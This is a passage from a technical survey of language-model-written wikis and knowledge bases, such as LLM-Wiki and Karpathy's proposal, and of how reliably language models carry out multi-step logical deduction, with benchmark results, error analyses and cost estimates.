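The gains were small. The team simulated a user who supplied the key fact, taken from the data set, whenever the system got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OpenBookQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. But the underlying model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly, without a proof, so the corrected system beat it by less than two points on each test.

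Eight of the team's colleagues then corrected the system on five questions it had answered wrongly. Its score on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%, but those questions depended on the five facts the colleagues had just taught it.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that remained after the simulated teaching. In 27 of them, the store contained the necessary fact but the search did not return it, and in 12 the store lacked the fact. Retrieving irrelevant sentences also caused errors. When asked which animal breathes water with gills, TeachMe correctly chose salmon at first, but switched to penguins after the search returned a sentence about animals that navigate by magnetic patterns. The store held at most about 2,000 facts, and the team warned that a larger one might contain conflicting facts, which TeachMe had no way to detect.

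### Karpathy's proposal

TeachMe still relies on people for its knowledge. Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *LLM Wiki*, proposed leaving the writing to the model. Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, published the idea in April as a short text that users can paste into a coding agent. The complaint behind it is that a model answering questions about a set of documents usually has to find and combine the same fragments again for every question, so nothing accumulates. Karpathy's remedy has three layers:

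- The raw sources are documents that the user collects. The model reads them but never changes them.
- The wiki is a folder of linked pages in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. The model writes all of them.
- The schema is a file of instructions that tells the model how to organize the wiki and what to do when a new source arrives.

When the user adds a source, the model writes a summary page, updates the index and revises related pages, perhaps 10 to 15 of them. To answer a question, it reads the index, opens the relevant pages and cites them. The user can ask the model to save a good answer as a new page. From time to time, the model also checks the whole wiki for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links, and pages that no other page links to.

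Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, and that a model makes the upkeep nearly effortless. If so, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck of expert systems would mostly disappear, because nobody would have to write formulas or even sentences. But the proposal contains no measurements.

Letting the model write the knowledge base also weakens the guarantee that comes with a grounded answer. Grounding keeps out whatever the model merely remembers or invents as long as people write the pages. Once the model writes them, it can add an invented statement, and every later answer that uses that statement will count as grounded. A reader who wants the original guarantee has to trace the statement back to the raw sources.

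### LLM-Wiki

The system that Ming and colleagues used for the question about the two film directors is a tested version of this idea, called LLM-Wiki. It compiles a collection passage by passage:

1. A language model reads the wiki's index and selects up to five existing pages related to the new passage.
2. It writes new pages or changes to old ones, along with links and index entries.
3. Ordinary programs check the format and the links. A language model checks the facts against the source and compares a sample of related pages with each other.
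4. The program repairs the simple errors and saves the pages.

From 3,440 passages, this procedure produced 5,825 pages, plus a separate archive of the sources. A page looks like this, in shortened form:

```
John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst
Aliases:   Johann V von Anhalt-Zerbst, ...
Facts:     born 4 September 1504 in Dessau; ...
Related:   Ernest I, Prince of Anhalt-Dessau (father)
Sources:   Wikipedia paragraph on John V
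```

The line of aliases serves the same purpose as the rule that flu is another name for influenza, but the model writes it without being asked about any particular pair of names.

The model that answers questions has two tools. `wiki_search` searches page names, aliases, tags and descriptions before the full text, and returns a list of candidate pages. `wiki_read` opens pages or a directory's index. Suppose the question is when John V's father died. The date is a bridge fact, so a single search using the question's wording may well miss it. The model instead searches for John V and opens his page. It then follows the link to Ernest I, without a second search, and reads that he died on 12 June 1516. For open-ended questions, the model can start from a directory's index and choose pages from there.

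This works only if the compiling model created the link. Like the designer of a formal vocabulary, the model must choose which relations to record before anyone asks a question. But it can describe each relation in natural language, and the agent can still search if a link is missing.

The Error Book is a file in which the system records mistakes made during compiling. Each entry describes an error, its probable cause and a rule for avoiding it, such as never linking to a page that is not in the index. The program adds the rule from every open entry to the prompt for later passages. It periodically rechecks the affected pages and closes the entry if the error is gone. Ordinary code repairs structural errors after every batch of passages, and a language model repairs content errors at longer intervals.

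Ming and colleagues tested LLM-Wiki on the first 500 questions of each of three data sets. Every method searched only the paragraphs that came with those questions, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model from 2026, did all the compiling and answering. The main method compared with LLM-Wiki was LightRAG, which builds a graph of entities and relations and searches it. The table gives F1 scores, and its last three rows are versions of LLM-Wiki, each with one component removed.

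| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 55.1 | 45.6 | 63.8 |
| One embedding search, five passages | 76.4 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| LightRAG | 81.9 | 65.9 | 84.7 |
| LLM-Wiki | 83.9 | 73.9 | 91.1 |
| Same agent, original passages instead of pages | 77.8 | 66.9 | 84.4 |
| Compiled pages, one search only | 72.2 | 60.1 | 78.9 |
| No Error Book | 80.1 | 69.9 | 87.7 |

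LLM-Wiki beat LightRAG by 8 points on MuSiQue but by only 2 on HotpotQA, and a 2-point difference could be chance with 500 questions. GLM-5.1 scores high without retrieval, evidently because it has memorized many of the answers, so the test measures its memory as well as its use of the wiki.

The comparison also favors LLM-Wiki because its agent could make up to 15 tool calls, while the rival methods retrieved only once. The tests that removed one component are more informative. When the same agent used the original passages instead of the compiled pages, it roughly matched LightRAG on two of the three sets, so the pages themselves added 6 to 7 points. With only one search, the compiled pages did worse than the original passages, so compiling helped only when the agent could move from page to page.

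On a fourth test, AuthTrace, models can rely less on what they memorized in training. It asks about 860 texts by five modern Chinese prose writers, and GLM-5.1 scored only 14.0% without retrieval. LLM-Wiki scored 70.4%, about 2 points more than HippoRAG 2, another graph-based method. It led by almost 9 points on questions that required four or more texts. On questions about a single text it trailed by about 2 points, probably because a compiled page leaves out details in the original.

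### What a wiki costs to build and use

In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) tested whether compiling such a wiki is worthwhile. Cochran preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and decision rules before scoring any answers. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 13 questions about 24 research papers, either by browsing a wiki it had compiled from them or by reading passages returned by a single search. Two other language models scored the answers.

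The wiki did much better than the single search at connecting findings from different papers, averaging 9.9 out of 10 against 3.3 on the four questions chosen to test this. But the agent used about 127,000 tokens per question with the wiki, 21 times as many as with the single search. Cochran had predicted that a wiki would take many tokens to build but few to use, so that it would save tokens overall after enough questions. Using the wiki also took many tokens, so it never saves tokens overall.

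In a third method, the model split each question into two to five smaller ones, and the program ran the ordinary search for each. This closed about 94% of the gap with the wiki in connecting papers and used less than a third as many tokens. It took longer than browsing the wiki because the searches ran one after another. Longer answers may explain part of these gains. The wiki's answers were almost twice as long as those from the single search, and scores rose with length across all three methods.

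Cochran's first version also reported that citations supported the claims much more often for the wiki than for the single search. That result came from a mistake in the scoring program, which cut off every cited passage at 1,500 characters. This shortened nearly all the passages cited after the single search and none of the wiki excerpts. Cochran corrected the mistake and withdrew the claim. Two people checked 100 of the claims. Both judged 78% of the single-search claims supported, while one judged 78% of the wiki's claims supported and the other 86%. These figures don't measure whether the wiki matches the papers, because its answers cite wiki pages and Cochran did not compare those pages with the papers.

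The resources an agent uses depend heavily on how it accesses the pages. Ming and colleagues' agent read about three or four pages per question and took roughly as long as a single embedding search. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026), another preregistered study, varied only how the agent accessed a 709-page wiki. Progressive disclosure means giving the agent short summaries first and full pages only on request. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 40 questions twice under each combination of four wiki versions, all with identical page text, and three sets of permissions, for 960 runs.

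The plan was to avoid loading the wiki's 150-kilobyte index for every question, but in a pilot run the agent never loaded it anyway. It guessed from the question where the page would be and opened that page directly. In Karpathy's proposal, the model reads the index first, but a capable agent apparently does not need to.

The next table compares the original wiki with a version that added one-line summaries and a keyword search tool. The quality scale runs from 0 to 8.

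| What the agent could do | Change in cost | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, and use the new tool where available | −30% | +0.13 |
| Also search file names and contents freely | −34% | +0.30 |
| Read files, with the index or search results already in the prompt | −58% | −0.39 |

The new version was cheaper in every case, partly because the agent opened pages more selectively. It cited 4.2 pages per answer instead of 6.1. Averaged over all runs, quality stayed within the margin of 0.5 points that Cochran had set in advance, but the result in the last row was too uncertain to show this. On correctness and completeness alone, the new version was slightly but measurably worse.

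The quality scores were also less reliable than the plan required. Cochran rated 144 answers by hand, and agreement between these ratings and the scoring model's was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The plan required at least 0.60 and, if agreement fell short, a revised scoring guide and new scores. Cochran kept the original scores and reported the departure from the plan. The cost savings do not depend on the scores.

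### Broken links and unsupported statements

The most common errors found in LLM-Wiki's four test wikis were links to pages that did not exist, which made up 29% to 64% of the total. Badly formatted source references made up another 19% to 29%. Ordinary code can detect both and often repair them. Unsupported facts accounted for 6% to 13%, and contradictions between pages for 2% to 7%. These last two shares may well be too low, because a program can check every link, but finding content errors takes a language model, and the system checked only samples for contradictions.

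Models are unreliable at catching unsupported statements. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 notes that language models had written about long conversations for later use. Some notes seemed unsupported only because the model had cited too few passages. After a wider search of the conversations, 17% to 21% of all notes were still unsupported. Many of these combined true facts into a claim that nobody had made. For example, a note that someone moved to Boston because of a new job needs evidence for the reason as well as for the move and the job.

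The three language models that Liu and Zhao used as verifiers accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes. With the most detailed checking procedure, one of them, Qwen3, accepted 91% of the supported notes and 77% of the unsupported ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a note was supported. Only 78 notes were unsupported, so the percentages for them are rough.

### Errors that become premises

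An unsupported statement does more harm in a knowledge base than in a single answer. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a model can retrieve a faulty record, infer a general rule from it and write new records based on that rule. The mistake then appears in several places that seem to confirm one another. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) adds that a wiki tends to protect pages that many others link to, because removing them would break those links. If such a page is wrong, newer evidence against it becomes easier to dismiss.

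Repeated rewriting can damage even correct material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of general lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles when it used those lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it used lessons written from all the solutions at once. The damage therefore came from the repeated rewriting, in which the model dropped details and extended rules to cases where they did not apply.

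GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also got worse eventually when it managed its own notes on a similar stream of puzzles. Its score rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Agents that could keep raw records did about twice as well as those that had to summarize everything. Lessons about puzzles differ from encyclopedia pages, so this is indirect evidence about wikis, but it supports Karpathy's rule that the model must never change the raw sources. It also suggests occasionally rebuilding a page from its sources instead of editing the last version again.

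When new information makes old statements outdated, the model has to find and replace all of them. *EvoWiki* (2026) tests a system that maintains a wiki from records of successive meetings. Of the system's 212 errors, 15% occurred because it failed to overwrite an old entry and 13% because it read an outdated one. The largest group, 27%, occurred because facts were never added to the wiki.

Some wikis deliberately keep old statements after correcting them. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes one with an original claim that it could answer all 20 questions in each of two areas. An audit found evidence for only 14 answers in one area and 12 in the other, and later work raised both counts to 18. The wiki keeps all three stages and links them, so a reader can see why the claim changed. But a search could return the original page without its correction.

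### Finding contradictions

Comparing every page with every other soon becomes impractical, because a wiki of 5,825 pages has about 17 million pairs and a language model would have to judge each one. A user who commented on Karpathy's post therefore compares each new source only with the pages it changes. Periodic checks extend only to pages up to two links away, since pages on unrelated subjects rarely conflict. Minor conflicts stay in the wiki with a note. If a conflict is serious, a short program that doesn't use a language model blocks further changes until the user resolves it. The user concedes that this method can miss a conflict between two old pages that are many links apart.

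Conflicts are much easier to find in a formal knowledge base if somebody has written down constraints on its facts. Given the constraint that nobody has two birth dates, a program can sort the facts by person and list every violation without comparing unrelated entries. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) enforces constraints on types, such as that a film's director must be a person, across Wikidata, a very large knowledge graph that volunteers maintain. Such checks are exact, but they find only the conflicts that a constraint describes, so they accept a false birth date if it is the only one listed for that person.

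Ordinary sentences often don't make clear whether they conflict, as with "birds can fly" and "penguins cannot fly". A program must report some exceptions to catch real errors, but reporting every one would overwhelm its user.

### Withdrawing a statement

After finding a conflict, a language model must still decide which statement to remove. The standard theory of this problem is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It distinguishes contraction, which gives up a belief, from revision, which adds a new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. As *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, contraction must remove the belief unless it is a logical truth, and should lose as little information as possible.

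Suppose an engine stores the beliefs that armor is made of metal and that things made of metal conduct electricity, and derives from them that armor conducts electricity. To give up the conclusion, it must also give up at least one of the premises, or it will derive the conclusion again. The theory requires this but does not determine which premise to drop, so the engine needs to rank the premises by how readily each should be given up.

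A wiki has no such requirement. A model can delete the sentence that armor conducts electricity but leave both premises on other pages, and it may infer the sentence again when it answers the next question. AGM also requires that equivalent formulations of a belief have the same effect, according to *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026). But in a wiki, wording affects which pages a search returns and how a model reads them.

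Withdrawing a premise raises the opposite question, namely which conclusions have to go with it. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 answered it by storing the reasons for each belief. The armor example could look like this:

```
1. A suit of armor is made of steel.       source A
2. Steel is a metal.                       source B
3. Metals conduct electricity.             source B
4. A suit of armor is made of metal.       from 1 and 2; also source C
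5. A suit of armor conducts electricity.   from 3 and 4
```

If source A turns out to be wrong, the program removes sentence 1. Sentence 4 stays because source C also supports it, and sentence 5 stays too. If source C is also withdrawn, sentences 4 and 5 lose their last support and the program removes them. The program needs only the list of reasons to do this and doesn't have to understand the sentences.

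Language models often fail at the same task when they have to do it by reading. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, to choose the candidate who has priority or, if no one does, the one with the highest score. All of them chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the statement that the chosen candidate had priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly in 93.1% of cases. When the original candidate also had the highest score, and so should have remained the choice, the models were right in only 46.7% of cases. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the withdrawn reason, although another reason still supported it.

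Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped by only about 3 points on average across four data sets. Training on the task helped much more, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. Larger models may do better, but a program that recomputes its conclusions from the remaining premises cannot make this mistake.

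A wiki can avoid part of the problem because a program can delete a sentence before the model's next session, so the model never has to ignore it. But the pages that the model wrote while the sentence was there remain. Ming and colleagues' pages list their sources, so when a source turns out to be wrong, a reader can tell which pages to check but not which sentences depend on it. If the wiki recorded the reasons for each sentence, Doyle's method could work on ordinary text. However, the model would have to update those reasons every time it merged or reworded statements, and a missing reason would cause the program to delete something true.

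## Errors in the reasoning steps and their cost

Doyle's method removes a conclusion once its reasons no longer hold, but it assumes that the conclusion followed from those reasons. That assumption is safe in a formal engine, whereas a language model may make a mistake at any step. Each step also usually requires a call to the model.

### What a logic engine guarantees

An inference rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, if everything made of metal conducts electricity and a suit of armor is made of metal, then the armor must conduct electricity. If every step in a proof is sound and the premises are true, the conclusion is true no matter how many steps the proof has. Soundness depends only on the form of the rule, so a program can prove it once for all uses. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, used the solver Z3 to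 prove the soundness of 137 rules from fifteen logical systems.

A sound engine can still reach false conclusions if its premises are false. Soundness also does not guarantee completeness, the ability to find every conclusion that follows from the premises. For example, a sound engine with a depth limit can miss a long proof.

A language model given the two armor premises predicts which words are likely to come next. Training made good conclusions likely on the training examples, but nothing rules out a bad one on a new input. The wording of the premises, an irrelevant sentence or something the model learned about armor in training can all change the result. Researchers can measure the model's error rate only on a sample of questions, and that rate applies only to similar questions.

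### Tests on fine-tuned models

The RuleTaker models of 2020 answered about 99% of questions correctly, but three studies soon showed that this figure depended heavily on the sample of problems.

In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on RuleTaker questions until it got 99.3% right, then trained a second network to find changes that would fool it. This attacker could negate the question, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule of the same effect. For example, if Alan is small, "Sarah is tall" can become "If Alan is small then Sarah is tall". A logic program computed the correct answer to each altered question. The attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time overall, 19.3% when the proof needed one sentence from the input and 47.4% when it needed three or more.

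The model often failed when the statement it had to judge appeared inside a rule, as "Dave is big" does in "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big". Yang and colleagues credit this finding to Richardson and Sabharwal, but it comes from Gaskell and colleagues. The model also tended to keep its answer after the attacker deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof, as if it had checked only the nearer steps. Further training on the altered questions raised its accuracy on them from 71.4% to 96.9%. This repaired the weaknesses the attacker had found, but the model may have others.

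*RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) tests how language models handle small edits to logical rules. For example, if Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, then it is true that Erin is kind. The answer becomes "unknown" if the rule requires Charlie to be "tall and round", but stays "true" if it requires "tall or round". The fine-tuned models were almost perfect on ordinary test questions, but on sets of edited ones, RoBERTa averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a version of T5 with 11 billion weights averaged 0.61. Three computer science graduate students averaged 0.88. Negation caused the most trouble. Scores also fell by about a fifth when rules were reworded into logically equivalent ones, such as "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall".

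The RuleTaker questions were also easy. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, found that a standard solver almost never had to undo a choice and try another on them. They built harder questions by asking whether all the statements in a set could be true together. This is almost always possible for a random set with few statements and almost never for one with many, so they took most examples from in between, where the chances are about even. Models with 97.5% and 98.7% accuracy on ordinary RuleTaker questions got 57.7% and 59.6% on a hard version, where guessing gets 50%.

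Training on hard problems greatly improved accuracy, with T5 reaching 93.4% on problems with 5 to 12 true-or-false variables. On problems larger than those in training, its accuracy on the hard cases fell from 80.7% with 20 variables to 51.8% with 50. A procedure that solved small problems by following the rules of logic would not decline to chance on larger ones.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Most of the models in these early studies were small, and their developers had fine-tuned them on one narrow type of question. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five recent general-purpose models without fine-tuning them. Most were small and fast, such as GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives their average accuracy on four sets of questions. ProverQA is the hardest, with six to nine reasoning steps per question.

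| Questions | Model reasons briefly in words | Prover runs a translation of the whole question | Prover checks the model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |

In the last column, the model writes a proof as a list of steps and gives a verdict. A program translates each step into first-order logic, and a theorem prover keeps the steps it can confirm. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and the confirmed steps. This corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 right answers wrong. The models had often derived useful intermediate facts without reaching the conclusion.

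The FOLIO scores may be closer to the highest achievable score than they look. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked one part of the data set and found that 8.4% of the answer labels were wrong. If the labels in Canoğlu and Qara's test are wrong at a similar rate, a perfect reasoner would score only about 92%.

Near-perfect scores on PrOntoQA are weak evidence of how well models reason over long chains, because the published questions stop at four or five steps, as *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) points out. The paper also warns against comparing accuracy across depths when the answers are unbalanced. In such data, answering "unknown" to every question, which takes no reasoning, yields 66% accuracy at depth 0 but only 4% at depth 5.

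A question's stated depth can also exceed the number of steps it requires. Juran and colleagues counted the steps that every possible proof of a statement must contain. ProofWriter's five-step questions have 4.7 such steps on average, while those in FLD×2, a data set for training models in deduction, have only 2.1 because shortcuts let a proof skip the others. The team then built plain-English questions with up to 20 steps, all of them necessary. The next table shows accuracy on the questions whose premises prove or disprove the statement.

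| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |

The better models therefore no longer have the old difficulty with five-step proofs, even without special training. The difficulty persists in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, which usually answered that nothing followed. In every case the team traced by hand, the premise the model reported as missing was in the text.

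Wording remains a problem even for a model with a perfect score in that table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only 58% right on 161 FLD×2 questions whose proofs use a general rule, although those proofs are much shorter. FLD×2 often writes such rules with "some" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed", and both DeepSeek and gpt-oss took them to be about a single case. When Juran and colleagues changed only this word, to "everything" for instance, DeepSeek's accuracy rose to 63% and that of gpt-oss rose from 59% to 66%. Both gains are uncertain because there were so few questions, and most of the errors remained. A knowledge base written by many people will contain many odd phrasings of general rules, so its users may see this failure more often than failures on long chains.

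In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) avoided ambiguity by writing their problems in Prolog notation. Eight reasoning models had to decide whether a query was provable without running the program. Depth is the length of the longest branch of the proof. The models were almost perfect near depth 0, but beyond depth 10 most of them approached 50% accuracy, the level of guessing. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20.

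These results are lower than DeepSeek's perfect score on proofs of similar depth, but the tasks differ in size. At depth 22 a program fills about 62,000 tokens, and the proof of a provable query uses every rule in it, so the proof has far more than 22 steps. Depth and length each lowered accuracy. In a further test of four open models, with programs held at about 2,600 tokens, accuracy still fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10.

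The typical error was again to call provable queries unprovable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this for 97 of 100 at depth 22. Correct answers could also rest on wrong reasoning. At the same depth, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable but named the missing fact in only 34 cases.

Missing a proof does less harm in a knowledge-base system than inventing a conclusion, provided the system reports "unknown". Under the closed-world assumption, however, the system answers "false" when it misses a proof. The 2026 tests do not repeat the attacks and small edits of 2022, so they do not show whether those weaknesses remain. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably do better on all of these tests.

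### How step errors add up

Suppose a system builds a proof of ten steps and each step is correct with probability 0.95. The chance that the whole proof is correct depends on how the errors relate to each other:

```
Errors are independent             0.95^10          ≈ 0.60
No two errors fall in one proof    1 − 10 × 0.05    = 0.50
All errors fall in the same proofs                    0.95
```

NELLIE and NLProofS score a proof by its weakest step, so both would give 0.95 to a proof with ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right, and the same score to a proof with a hundred such steps. This minimum is the highest probability of a fully correct proof that the step probabilities allow. Entailer multiplies the step probabilities, which gives 0.60 for the ten-step proof, the probability that every step is right if errors are independent. With independent errors, a ten-step proof that is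 right 95% of the time needs steps that are each right about 99.5% of the time.

Real errors are probably not independent. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested models on proofs about SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary. It reports that OpenAI's o4-mini got 97.2% of steps and 93.5% of whole derivations right, with an average of 7.9 steps per derivation. If errors were independent, only about 80% of derivations would be right. If both figures describe the same proofs, the wrong steps must cluster, averaging three or four per faulty proof. An early mistake may cause later ones, or a few proofs may be much harder than the rest.

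A proof with a wrong step can still reach a true conclusion, so these calculations apply to the proof and not to the answer. Answers are often more accurate than proofs, so a system can look reliable even when its explanations are poor.

### Why a wider search can make proofs worse

How much a verifier helps depends on the share of proposed steps that are valid. Suppose a language model proposes 100 possible steps for a goal, of which only 5 are valid, and a good verifier accepts 90% of the valid steps and 5% of the invalid ones. On average, it accepts 4.5 valid steps and 4.75 invalid ones, so just over half of the steps it accepts are wrong.

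A narrower search may do better. If the model tends to list its best ideas first, the first 20 candidates might include 4 of the 5 valid steps:

| Candidates checked | Valid | Invalid | Accepted valid | Accepted invalid | Valid share of accepted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 4 | 16 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 82% |
| All 100 | 5 | 95 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |

A system that picked among the accepted steps at random would get a three-step proof entirely right 55% of the time with the narrow search and 12% with the wide one. Real systems rank steps by score, which helps if valid steps tend to score higher. But the ranking also favors invalid steps whose scores are much too high, and a wider search finds more of those. The wide search also finds the fifth valid step, which is sometimes the only one that leads back to stored sentences. More searching can therefore raise the number of questions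 answered while lowering the quality of the proofs. NELLIE, with 120 candidates for each goal, operates in this range.

Verifiers that have been tested are weaker than the one in the example, but more of the steps they check are good. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, 27% of the proposed steps were good enough. On science questions, GPT-4 accepted 90% of the good steps, but only 55% of the steps it accepted were good. A small model trained on GPT-4's labels accepted 57% of the good steps, and 68% of the steps it accepted were good. The team preferred the stricter model because a bad step also wastes the search that follows from it. That choice makes sense when a statement has many possible proofs, but when there is only one, the stricter model will often reject it.

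### What a second check can repair

If a second verifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would reduce the accepted steps in the example to 4.05 valid and 0.24 invalid, so about 94% of them would be valid.

But verifiers seldom make independent mistakes, because language models learn from much of the same text, and a model that checks its own work uses the same knowledge that produced it. Suppose that 3 of the 4.75 invalid steps passed because the model has learned something false, such as that all birds can fly. Those 3 will pass every later check, so after a second check only 57% of the accepted steps are valid.

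Repetition works best on occasional mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on formal proofs and found that they often wrote an invalid step and then rejected the same step when shown it alone. Checking each step separately, without the rest of the proof, should catch many of these errors. It also catches steps that look acceptable only because they lead to the desired answer.

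Checking can't supply a step that the model never proposed, and missed proofs were the main failure in the 2026 tests. Canoğlu and Qara's prover helps because it searches for the missing steps itself. On ProverQA, it raised accuracy by 13.8 points over the verdicts that the models had attached to their own proofs. Like any solver, though, it depends on a language model to translate the sentences. Their system also leaves every "true" or "false" verdict unchanged, no matter how few of the supporting steps the prover confirmed.

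### The price of a step

Yang and colleagues list the amount of computation among the open problems of the sentence-based design. Each deduction typically requires running a large language model once, so problems that need very many deductions are almost impossible to solve. A symbolic step, by contrast, only compares and copies a few symbols. An ordinary Prolog interpreter took half a second on the largest of Al-Negheimish and colleagues' programs, which GPT-5.5 often got wrong after reasoning for a long time.

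The cost of checking reasoning steps grows quickly in a search. Suppose a backward chainer considers ten ways to split each goal, and each split leaves one new goal to prove. Over five levels, it has to check 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 splits. At an assumed price of a hundredth of a cent per check, one question costs about $11. A tenfold price drop cuts this to $1.11, but adding a sixth level brings it back to $11. Lower prices alone therefore allow little extra depth, and systems such as NELLIE rely on retrieval and score cutoffs to avoid most of the search.

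Falling prices make more difference to checking, because its cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If a model judges each step three times with independent errors and the program takes the majority verdict, the error rate per step falls from 5% to about 0.7%. The chance of getting ten steps right rises from 60% to 93%, for three times the price. The gain is smaller when the judgments share errors, as in the example of the birds, so the money may then be better spent on a different kind of check.

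One call per step also describes the systems of 2020 to 2023 better than current models. A reasoning model can write a proof of 13 or more steps in a single call, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. That is cheaper per step, but it loses the safeguard of Selection-Inference, which hides the question and the unselected sentences from the model that draws each conclusion. The rounds of a loop also have to run one after another, because each may need the previous one's conclusion, so a cheaper call does not shorten the wait unless it is also faster.

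### "Usually", "likely" and exceptions

The discussion so far assumes that a step is either valid or invalid. But many useful sentences are only usually true, and even a perfect reasoner can't guarantee that conclusions drawn from them are true. Yang and colleagues observe that a word such as "likely" makes the reasoning probabilistic, and that researchers had paid little attention to this in sentence-based systems.

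Some arguments that combine a "usually" rule with another rule are safe. If suits of armor are usually made of metal, and everything made of metal conducts electricity, then suits of armor usually conduct electricity. The argument that penguins usually fly, because penguins are birds and birds usually fly, has nearly the same wording but fails. Replacing "usually" with a percentage doesn't fix this by itself. If 90% of the As are Bs and 90% of the Bs are Cs, the share of As that are Cs can be anything from 0% to 100%, because the As may be an unusual group of Bs. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 to get 81% assumes that they are typical. A language model's training data may show that penguins are unusual birds, but it is unlikely to show which customers or machine parts in a private knowledge base are unusual.

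Exceptions raise a related problem. A logic program can include them in the rule, here for an invented drug:

```
MayTake(X, drug) ⇐ Adult(X) ∧ not KidneyDisease(X)
```

Prolog's "not" relies on the closed-world assumption, so the engine approves the drug for any patient whose records don't mention kidney disease. The approval can be wrong if the records are incomplete, but the rule at least shows which record matters.

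In a collection of sentences, "Adults may take this drug" and "Patients with kidney disease must not take this drug" may appear on different pages. A search about an adult patient can easily return the general sentence without the exception. The model then reasonably concludes that the patient may take the drug. A verifier that receives only the general sentence accepts this conclusion, even if the patient has kidney disease, because the exception was never retrieved.

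A system can reduce this risk by searching for exceptions before it stores a conclusion based on a general rule, with a query such as "who must not take this drug?". This adds at least one search and usually another model call to every such step. Finding no exception doesn't prove that none exists, so the stored conclusion should keep its "usually" or "unless". If a later step drops that word, the system will treat the conclusion as always true.

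### What an entailment score measures

An entailment model's score rates how well the premises support the conclusion, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the conclusion has a 90% chance of being true. Entailer's step from the premise that copper is magnetic to the conclusion that pennies are magnetic deserves a score near 1, although the conclusion is false. A low score is not evidence that the conclusion is false either, because a true statement may have been paired with the wrong premises.

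The score also reflects how people labeled the training examples, and people disagree about what counts as a valid step. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, pairs of annotators who followed a rubric of more than 30 conditions agreed 79% of the time before they discussed their differences. In two earlier collections with looser instructions, agreement was 70% and 61%. A model trained on such labels estimates what an annotator would accept, which differs from how often the conclusions are true.

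A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a step is valid only if about nine in ten steps with that score are valid. Builders can test this by having people judge a few hundred steps from their own knowledge base and comparing the results with the scores. Asking the model how sure it is does not replace the test. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that many models' stated confidence was too high when filling gaps in proofs, which made a simple confidence cutoff unreliable.

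Words like "usually" also make a confidence score ambiguous. Suppose a museum's records state that 80% of its suits of armor are steel, and the system concludes that a certain suit is steel. A score of 0.8 could reflect only the one suit in five that is an exception, or doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the records. More checking can reduce the second kind of doubt, but reducing the first takes a new fact about that suit. If the system keeps only the score, its user can't tell which of the two is needed.
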